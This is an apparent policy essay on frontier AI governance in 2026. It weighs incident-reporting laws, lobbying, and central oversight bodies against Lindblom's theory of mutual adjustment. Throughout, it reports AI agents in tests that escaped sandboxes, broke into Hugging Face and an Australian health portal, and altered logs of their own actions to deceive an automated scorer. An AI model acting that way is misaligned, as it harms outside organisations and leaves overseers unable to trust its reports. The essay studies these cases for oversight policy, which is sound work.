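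| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the model | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Possibly |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases in Illinois | State officials | Not in force until January 2027 |
| Australia's planned rules | Probably misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents | Undecided | Undecided | Not yet law |

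At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the harm was far from catastrophic. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

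SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not cover the agents' changes to the logs of their own actions. However, their deception was mainly aimed at an automated scorer, and the law covers deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case that it did not have to file a report, though California could have disputed that.

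Senator Scott Wiener thinks his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and he has a fair argument. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, as long as the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 to cover models in training and testing. Its proposed amendment would require developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack fits this description well. But monitoring would help the state only if the amendment also required developers to report what they found.

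The Code of Practice fits these cases better. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If the duty applied to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it, and Anthropic had until 29 July for its own cases. Both companies went public around those dates, so a report would mainly have added detail rather than earlier warning. For the Medicare incident, the deadline would have been 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before OpenAI told anyone in Australia.

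The AI Office might not have been entitled to that report. The Medicare portal is outside Europe, Australian officials considered the damage minor, and the agent was an internal one that OpenAI hadn't released. The Hugging Face attack also involved an unreleased research model, and it happened before the Commission could fine anyone for not reporting.

The public can't tell whether any company has filed an incident report under these rules. Companies send their California reports through a confidential channel that Cal OES, the state's emergency office, describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests but lets the state pass them to its legislature or the federal government. Cal OES's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State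 of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state privacy and consumer protection committee, admitted at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but this communication could have been anything from a phone call to a formal filing. Anthropic's account of its three cases mentions no contact with a government.

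### What each actor did next

The developers changed some of their own plans. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began and temporarily halted some AI training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported days later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

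These decisions were expensive, and no government is known to have ordered any of them. Five months before it halted training, Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to pause, so a company's published pledges are an imperfect guide to what it will do after a scare. But OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves how long to stop and what would count as fixing the problem.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. From these, they found that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were trying to learn how the scoring worked. This corrected a common belief that the agents had wanted to steal the answers.

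The outside investigators did not examine how well OpenAI had responded. Forlini gives the period they studied as 7 to 13 July, and Mission Local as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the first warnings in May and the week after the attack, when OpenAI still didn't know it was responsible. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess its safeguards or its investigation. METR called the access "an excellent precedent", which is fair for access to transcripts. Anthropic also planned a METR review of its own cases.

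Law enforcers can ask the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to pursue. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general told the company to keep its documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it is weak evidence that the FTC was reacting to the attack.

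Australia went furthest towards new law. Albanese set up a taskforce and ordered a review, and on 10 November his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from those penalties, which is sensible because a company that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason not to search its logs.

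OpenAI will probably face no consequences in Australia. In September, Albanese promised advice on whether to refer the case to the police, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The police later told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government has made the review's recommendations public but kept its findings private.

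More than two dozen U.S. House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Lau and colleagues report that it will respond quickly to incidents, using its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what caused them. Once Democrats take control of Congress in January, they also plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congressional committees can compel people to answer, which a caucus can't do.

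### Quick reactions and late warnings

Supporters of mutual adjustment can point to how quickly one disclosure led to others. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Anthropic started its review two days after that and published the results within a week. By early August, OpenAI and Meta had each confirmed a case from Irregular's tests. After the July attacks, OpenAI also began searching its past runs and found the Medicare break-in.

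The companies did all this without a coordinator, and mostly without a law requiring it. The damage was also limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen Australian patients' records. Lindblom's method depends on people being able to correct mistakes, and so far they have corrected these.

The other reading emphasizes how long outsiders didn't know about the incidents. Anthropic's first break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and Google's took about four months to become public. OpenAI withheld news of the Medicare incident for at least 29 days, and the press exposed the German website and Meta's case. No official body is known to have received reports of all these incidents, and the one American law already in force didn't require the largest one to be reported.

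Both readings fit the dates because they describe different stages. Once an incident was public, other actors responded within days or weeks. Before that, almost everything depended on what the developer noticed and when it chose to disclose it. There is good evidence that mutual adjustment shaped the response to public information, but only weak evidence that it helped make the information public.

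A victim can act as a watchdog only if it can detect the attack. In Lindblom's highway example, the churches could defend themselves without knowing why attendance had fallen, because they could see the empty pews. Similarly, Hugging Face didn't need to know who had attacked it. But Services Australia and two of Anthropic's victims saw nothing wrong until a developer wrote to them. Albanese wanted to know why his government's systems had missed the intruder, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

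Still, the lack of a coordinator doesn't explain every delay. OpenAI's management has authority over all its teams, but it didn't connect the warnings of May and June in time. Services Australia took four days to pass its news to the intelligence agency and eight to reach the prime minister's office.

The public also doesn't know how many cases are missing. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers didn't mean they'd had no incidents. Google and Meta had each confirmed one by the end of September.

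## Which risks and interests does the process leave undefended?

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company caught them itself. Lindblom's watchdog premise is that every important interest has a defender able to act like this. The table applies this premise to five groups with a stake in frontier AI.

| Interest | Main defenders | What they can do | Where the defence is weak |
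|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Their own lawyers, lobbyists and trade groups | Sue, lobby, withdraw products, move investment | Developers disagree with each other |
| Customers | Themselves, the FTC, the courts | Switch to another supplier, sue | They have little reason to look for harm to others |
| The American public | Voters, state legislatures, attorneys general, campaigners | Pass laws, sue, vote politicians out | They learn about most risks from developers |
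| People in countries with no frontier developer | Their own governments | Regulate or ban a product at home | They can't inspect or stop development abroad |
| Future people | Volunteers, such as researchers and charities | Persuade people alive now | Future people can't vote, pay or sue |

Developers have by far the best defenders. Smaller AI companies sometimes have a defender too, as when the FTC chairman objected to an antitrust exemption for the leading companies.

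Customers can usually protect themselves by switching to another developer, though they had less control in June, when Anthropic turned off two models for everyone in response to a government order. But customers mainly want a product that works. A firm that buys a coding agent doesn't pay for the damage if the next version breaks into a stranger's website during a test, so it has little reason to ask how the developer runs its tests.

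The American public can act through votes and courts, and in 2026 it was worried about AI. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). But people can't see the result of a model's biology test the way they can see a data centre, so they need someone to tell them which model to worry about.

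Australia is a rich country whose ministers can get a meeting with Sam Altman, but it has no frontier developer, and it waited 83 days to hear that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website. The EU can make demands because developers want to sell to its 450 million people, but a country of five million has much less to bargain with. Such a country can ban a model, but the developer may give up that market, and the ban won't stop someone abroad from using the model to make a pathogen that crosses the border.

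Future people depend entirely on others to defend their interests. The churches in Lindblom's highway example noticed the damage years later and responded, but people born in 2080 can't change a decision made in 2026, even if they notice the damage it caused. Future people's interests often coincide with those of people alive now, since neither group wants a catastrophe. They differ when a product brings benefits today and adds a small risk of permanent damage, because most of the people who would live with the damage get none of the early benefits. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them.

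### Risks that fall between mandates

A risk can also go undefended because no authority's mandate covers it. Most checks begin when a company prepares to sell a model. The federal early-access scheme covers the weeks before release, and the EU's AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. But a developer may use a model internally for months before those checks begin. The agent that entered the Australian website was internal, so no customer could have complained about it.

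California has partly closed this gap. SB 53 makes large developers send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. However, the developer writes the summary, and the office can't order the developer to stop using a model.

AI systems that help build their successors pose a different problem, because the danger may not appear in any single model. If AI agents halve the time it takes to develop the next model, outsiders have half as long to prepare for it. Only half of the company frameworks that METR compared covered this risk. The federal early-access scheme selects models by their hacking skill, so a model excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it. Trahan and Amodei have both proposed rules for these systems, but Congress had not passed any by December 2026.

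Nobody is responsible for the total risk from all developers. The three state laws address what each company does about its own models. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Each could truthfully call its own risk low, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, in a year and about 40% over five years.

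Companies can also underestimate the total risk by comparing each new model with those already available, as Meta does when it asks what its model would "uniquely enable". If each of ten successive models raises the number of people who could make a dangerous pathogen by 10%, each increase looks small, but the number ends up 2.6 times as high. American air pollution law deals with a similar problem by limiting the total pollution in the air, and states then have to plan how to divide the necessary cuts among polluters. Frontier AI has no such limit. The EU's AI Office could probably make the best estimate of the total risk, because it receives reports from most of the leading American developers, but it assesses each provider separately.

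### Lindblom's second thoughts about business

Mutual adjustment also requires that no actor can impose its will on the rest. In the 1960s Lindblom seemed to assume that when one group became too strong, others would generally organise against it. He later rejected this idea, as the political scientist Blokland explains in *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position that no other interest group can match.

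Lindblom's argument starts from the fact that companies in a market economy decide where to invest, what to build and whom to hire, and officials can't order them to invest or hire. But voters blame the government when jobs disappear. Officials therefore have to offer companies reasons to invest, and they consider the effect on business in almost everything they do. He thought this would happen without bribes or pressure, because any competent official understands that government "must often defer to business leadership". Companies add to this advantage with money, professional staff and easy access to ministers.

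Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates the argument with Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, one of Germany's poorer states. Tesla built the factory under provisional permits while environmental reviews and residents' objections continued. The state's economy minister was so pleased with the project that he photographed the site from a plane and posted the pictures online.

In his 1979 article, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, Lindblom limited his own theory further. He thought mutual adjustment worked on ordinary questions, such as how much to tax, but was weak or absent on "grand issues", which concern the basic structure of economic and political life. Most participants share the same beliefs about these issues, and business has helped to spread those beliefs.

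Whether anyone should build AI that is more capable than people is a grand issue in Lindblom's sense. The state laws require developers to explain how they manage the risks of building it and presuppose that they will build it. But the question is more open to political debate than Lindblom's theory suggests. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence. After winning re-election in Georgia in November, Senator Jon Ossoff attacked "tech titans" who warn that the AI they are creating risks human extinction while they build bunkers.

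Some of Lindblom's critics thought he had generalised from the United States. In a 1979 review that Blokland describes, Cedric Sandford wrote that British unions seemed to control output and employment as much as business did. Lindblom's book had already suggested an answer, that a market economy might need business to have so much influence that even modest challenges to it would damage growth. Margaret Thatcher's governments then greatly weakened the unions. Blokland thinks this proved Lindblom right, but one country's history isn't enough evidence to settle the matter.

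McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, attacked Lindblom's suggested remedy of copying the defence industry, where companies accept close government control in return for assured profits. McNaugher agreed that defence companies accept this control, but pointed out that many of them have no other customer. When the Atomic Energy Commission offered assured profits to companies that would build experimental nuclear plants, only a few accepted, because they could make plenty of money elsewhere. A government that wanted to control companies with other customers would therefore have to pay a great deal.

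McNaugher also doubted that officials would use this control well. To judge a company's decisions, they would have to duplicate much of its work. The Pentagon's own purchasing staff were also hard to direct, and McNaugher thought such bureaucracies could block good policy. In the early 1970s, the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the armed services to design weapons to a fixed cost. The early results were good, but by 1980 costs were rising again because the services kept asking for better performance.

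This is a strong objection to buying control over AI developers, who have millions of other customers. But it does little to answer Lindblom's diagnosis, because business can have the power he described even if the remedy is bad.

### What AI companies' money bought

AI companies' lobbying in Washington has grown quickly. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby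 en Washington* (2026).

The two companies spent about $9.4 million on lobbying in nine months, including the second-quarter figures from Quartz (2026). CAISI, the federal office that tests their models, gets $10 million for a whole year. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

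These totals don't show what the companies asked for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, claimed in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight, and in the 2026 elections the larger of the two main AI funding networks wanted stricter rules. The table uses NDTV Profit's figures.

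| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Backers include | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's New York primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

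Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as its rival spent opposing him.

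The industry's opponents also won some important races. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, won a seat in the House. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost in a heavily Republican state. It also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The figures combine the two industries, so they can't show how AI money did by itself.

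Public First looks like the counterforce Lindblom expected, and it appeared within months of its rival. But it depended partly on money from people at another frontier developer. Sledge reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a linked nonprofit, on condition that none of the company's money went to elections. The campaign for stricter rules was well funded because some people in the industry agreed with it. If all the developers agreed on a question, their opponents might have no comparable donor.

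OpenAI's employees also pushed back. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of them objected to the group's campaign against Bores.

Opponents of state regulation have tended to fail to block laws but win concessions on what they require, as in California and New York. Illinois, which added audits, is an exception. In Congress, opponents only need to prevent a law, which is much easier than passing one. As long as Congress doesn't act, most decisions about frontier AI stay with the developers.

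This supports Lindblom's view that business can obstruct policies it dislikes, but it doesn't show that governments always defer to AI companies. The Trump administration wants a large AI industry, yet it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The 43 cities that restricted data centres turned away investment, which Lindblom argues governments are reluctant to do. But a finished data centre employs few people, so a city loses less by refusing one than Brandenburg would have lost by refusing a factory with 12,000 jobs.

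### Errors that nobody can correct

Lindblom's method works if each mistake does limited damage and leaves people able to try again, as the AI break-ins of 2026 did. It fails if the first serious mistake kills millions of people, or if a mistake is irreversible, even when the damage comes slowly. A company that publishes a model's weights can't get the copies back if someone later finds that the model can help design a pathogen. The European Commission can order a recall, but that won't delete the files from private computers.

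A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that releases are safe. Suppose each new frontier model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of releasing 20 models without one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so most likely nothing would go wrong and people would conclude that the releases are safe. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% per release, they would need about 300 releases in a row without a catastrophe, assuming all the models were equally risky. Newer models are more capable, so older ones are an imperfect guide to their risk.

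Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse addressed this problem in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986). They studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and asked why there had been so few catastrophes. They concluded that regulators could still use trial and error if they started with more caution than the evidence required, tested for the worst dangers without waiting for an accident, and prepared for failures that nobody had predicted. Regulators could then relax or tighten the rules as they learned.

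Genetic engineering is the clearest example. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned the experiments it considered most dangerous and required stricter containment for the riskier ones it allowed. For some work, scientists had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, which gave some protection if a worker made a mistake. Researchers then tested whether engineered bacteria could infect animals with a virus. The danger proved smaller than many had feared, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules.

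Frontier AI has parts of this system. Some developers limit early access to their most capable models, and government institutes test models with reduced safeguards. The field is less prepared for surprises. SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and only makes developers describe how they respond to safety incidents. Unlike any AI regulator, the NIH also funded much of the research and could make that funding conditional on following its rules.

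Caution can also do harm. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society that forbids every risky trial also gives up the knowledge and wealth that would make it safer. He preferred to build up the ability to recover from harm. That is good advice for most dangers, including many AI failures, but it can't help with a harm that leaves nobody able to recover. Regulators therefore need some idea of which dangers could cause such harm, and they don't yet have good evidence about this for AI.

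### How far AI may advance before a law starts

People also have to correct errors faster than the technology changes. METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR found that this task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that it was doubling roughly every four months.

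If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) in *m* months. The table applies this formula to the time between the signing of each state law and the start of its main duties or, for Illinois, its audits.

| Law | Signed | Starts | Gap | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
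| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Illinois's audits | July 2026 | 2028 | 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |

Suppose the best model can complete an eight-hour task on the day a governor signs a law. At the faster pace, the best model could complete a 64-hour task by the time a law like New York's takes effect, and a task of about 180 hours, or more than four working weeks, by the time audits like Illinois's begin. If a legislature revised its law once a year, task length would double three times between revisions. Lindblom's reply to Dror, that small steps can follow each other quickly, is therefore less convincing for legislatures than for companies, which can change a policy in a week.

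The calculation assumes that the trend will continue, but it could slow down or speed up. METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, because it currently has too few long tasks. Task length also doesn't measure danger, so an 8-fold increase in task length doesn't mean an 8-fold increase in risk. A model that can do a month of bookkeeping may be harmless, while one that needs ten minutes to find a flaw in a hospital's software may not be.

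A legal duty to follow a safety framework can stay useful for years, because the developer can update the framework as its models change. A fixed definition of a reportable incident is more likely to go out of date. The Hugging Face attack fell outside California's definition less than ten months after Newsom signed it into law.

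## Would a central authority do better?

People who call for a central AI authority may want a body that can monitor the whole field or one that can give orders to every developer. The first kind could add up the small risks from ten developers, or notice that break-ins at three developers involved the same contractor. American aviation has both kinds. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can only recommend changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft.

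In 2026, organizations outside the companies rarely had both knowledge of a safety problem and the power to act on it. METR and Redwood read transcripts from the Hugging Face attack but couldn't order anyone to act. The US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June, but Anthropic says the government showed it little evidence.

Lindblom's argument mostly counts against a central body that gives orders, because a planner who sets all the rules has to understand the whole problem. A body that only watches for a few warning signs, such as the same flaw in several companies' models, can understand much less of it and still do its job.

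### What one body gains and loses

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, sets out the main arguments, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. The paper is about international organisations, but most of its points also apply within a country.

A central body has more authority. The World Trade Organization, for example, can authorise members to retaliate against a country that breaks the rules, and few environmental agreements have a comparable power. A central body is also more efficient, because governments send one delegation to one set of meetings, and small countries can't afford to staff dozens. It can also reduce forum shopping, in which a participant takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. In the 1980s, the United States moved negotiations on patents and copyright from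 the UN's intellectual property agency to the world trade talks, where it had more to bargain with.

But large central bodies are slow. Tariff talks among about twenty countries took less than a year in 1947, while the Uruguay Round, with more than 120, took over seven years. Central bodies can also be hard to adapt, because members may be unable to agree on changes when the problem they designed the body for changes. An industry would have only one regulator to capture. Strict rules may also drive away the countries that most need them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed body could do better than a fragmented system, but that a badly designed one, once locked in, could do worse.

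A mistake in a central rule also affects every developer at once. Suppose each of five regulators has a 10% chance of adopting a test that misses a dangerous capability, and their mistakes are unrelated. If every model has to pass all five regulators' tests, the capability goes undetected only if all five tests miss it, a 1 in 100,000 chance. With a single regulator, the chance is 1 in 10.

Several regulators are safer than one when they all check the same models, but more dangerous when each developer needs the approval of only one. The chance that at least one of the five has adopted the bad test is 41%, and in the second case one is enough to let through a harm that crosses borders. Both cases occur in frontier AI. A large American developer's public models face Californian and European rules, but a model it uses only internally may face one government's rules or none.

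Banking had a rule of this kind. From 2002, American banks had to hold about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities made from such mortgages. Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus argue in *Engineering the Financial Crisis* (2011) that this pushed many banks into the same bad investment, which they might not all have chosen otherwise. Economists disagree about how much the rule mattered, but it gave every bank an incentive to buy these securities.

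### Finance before and after 2008

In 2008, several federal agencies and the states each supervised some of America's financial firms. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on more than $500 billion of other people's debt, much of it through a unit in London. Its federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly dealt with savings banks. AIG's protection made the banks that bought it look safer, so their own supervisors had little reason to add up what AIG might owe everyone else. In September 2008, AIG couldn't meet its obligations, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent a wider collapse.

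Mortgage lenders also shopped for regulators. Countrywide, one of the largest, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Congress abolished that office three years later.

The same 2010 law created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which is chaired by the Treasury Secretary and includes the heads of the main federal financial regulators. A research office collects data for it. The council can place a large non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote, but on most other matters it can only make recommendations.

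The council's record is mixed. It designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital got rid of more than half its assets and lost the designation in 2016. The council's pressure may have worked, but GE Capital's parent company had other reasons to shrink it. MetLife sued and won the same year because a judge ruled that the council should have considered the cost to the company. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no companies on the list. It also pressed the securities regulator to tighten the rules for money market funds in 2014, but investors rushed to pull money out of those funds again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

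The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in 2016 that the council's powers might not be enough for its task, partly because regulators could ignore its recommendations. The rules on designation have also changed with the party in power. The council tightened them in 2023 and proposed to undo part of that in 2026 (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). The council's defenders can reply that nobody can count the crises it prevented.

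The diagnosis applies to AI better than the remedy does. In both banking and AI, danger can build up in the connections between companies while each company looks acceptable by itself. But bank supervisors had legal access to detailed accounts in standard formats, so a council could learn a lot just by pooling them. If the heads of CAISI, UK AISI and California's emergency office met every month, they would mostly pool what developers had chosen to show them.

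### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The American nuclear industry built its own central body after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies. INPO keeps the plants' grades confidential, but at a private annual meeting the chief executives hear how their plants compare.

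The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO wasn't solely responsible for the drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also imposed many new requirements after the accident.

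INPO's influence depended more directly on the NRC. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner did little. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, INPO took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left the next year.

Two oversight bodies can still miss the same problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

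AI developers could copy the inspections. Engineers from Google and OpenAI might find faults in Anthropic's test environments that an outsider would overlook. But most nuclear operators were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could show each other almost everything, while AI developers would be showing rivals how their next products work. AI developers also have less reason to think that one company's failure will hurt the others, since the Hugging Face attack didn't stop Google or Meta from selling models. And if the Frontier Model Forum had inspectors and a member ignored them, the inspectors would have no regulator to turn to, because the United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI.

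### Four proposals for AI

The table compares four proposals from 2026. Three would mainly improve the view, and the last would also create a rule-maker.

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would see | What it could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-prudential unit | Commerce Department at first, with partners abroad | Reports on capabilities, break-ins and safeguards inside all participating developers | Nothing during a voluntary pilot; tighter controls if Congress made it law |
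| Registry of crisis plans | A public authority | What each organisation intends to do in a given emergency | Nothing directly; organisations could lose a deposit or benefits |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The most capable models before release, and regular outside assessments | An evaluation, but no change or delay beyond the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Registrations and incident reports | Compliance with minimum rules for safety frameworks |

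"Macro-prudential" is a banking term for supervising the whole financial system rather than one bank at a time. Mehta would apply the idea to the AI that developers use internally. A government coordinator would collect reports in a standard format and look for patterns, such as one jailbreak that works on two companies' systems, or several companies crossing the same danger threshold within a few months. It would also track what the companies share, including cloud providers, test suites and outside tools. Such a coordinator might have connected the Irregular cases soon after Anthropic found the first one.

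The unit would then score each model. One score multiplies the computing power used in training by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and the other for how many systems it can reach. A model that took 10^27 operations to train, with 0.5 for independence and 0.02 for reach, would score 10^25. If the company then connected it to ten times as many systems, the score would be ten times as high, and the company would have to add safeguards. Another score counts hours of testing and gives more weight to testers with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weighting, 1,000 hours of independent testing through an ordinary interface count as 200, while 250 hours with access to the model's weights count in full.

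Requirements would also rise when the whole industry speeds up. But the first score measures independence and reach relative to the most advanced system so far. If every developer doubled the independence of its models, the relative numbers wouldn't change, and the scores wouldn't reflect the shared build-up that the unit exists to detect. Mehta adds other signals, including the rate of improvement on standard tests, that would reflect some of it.

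Mehta acknowledges that these scores would be estimates based on other estimates, whereas an auditor can check a bank's balance sheet. The scores could give false assurance by looking as precise as bank ratios. Banks also manipulate their own risk models, so the latest international rules stop a bank from using its own model to lower its measured risk below 72.5% of the standard calculation. AI developers would have similar reasons to choose flattering numbers. A government could also use the unit to pressure companies it dislikes. Mehta suggests sending reports to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, but after June's directive to Anthropic, a developer might hesitate to tell that bureau about a weakness.

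In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) assumes that prevention will sometimes fail and proposes a registry of emergency plans. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans for emergencies listed by an independent panel. A cloud provider might promise that if a developer reports a runaway agent, the provider will cut off the agent's computing within an hour. The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as a developer and a cloud provider each expecting the other to act first.

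In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each spent several days investigating the same attack without knowing that the other was doing so. A plan that required developers to search their own logs whenever an unknown AI agent attacks someone might have shortened the investigation. The plan wouldn't have helped in May and June, though, because OpenAI's staff had seen the warnings but not understood them.

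Companies would have reason to resist because, as Mengesha points out, vague intentions leave them freer to bargain with regulators and competitors. The proposal would therefore reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to government contracts and computing. Organisations that fail to act on their plans could lose a deposit. But someone would have to prove that the emergency described in the plan had occurred.

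Plans can also be fictional, and the sociologist Lee Clarke called some of them "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil companies' plan promised clean-up equipment at a spill within about five hours. The equipment took more than twelve, partly because the response barge was out of service. Mengesha's registry would include drills, which would expose a problem like that if the organisers were allowed to hold them unannounced.

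OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would also preempt the state frontier laws. CAISI would test the most capable models before release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Outside assessors approved by CAISI would regularly examine internal use, security and how much AI was speeding up AI research. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without a penalty.

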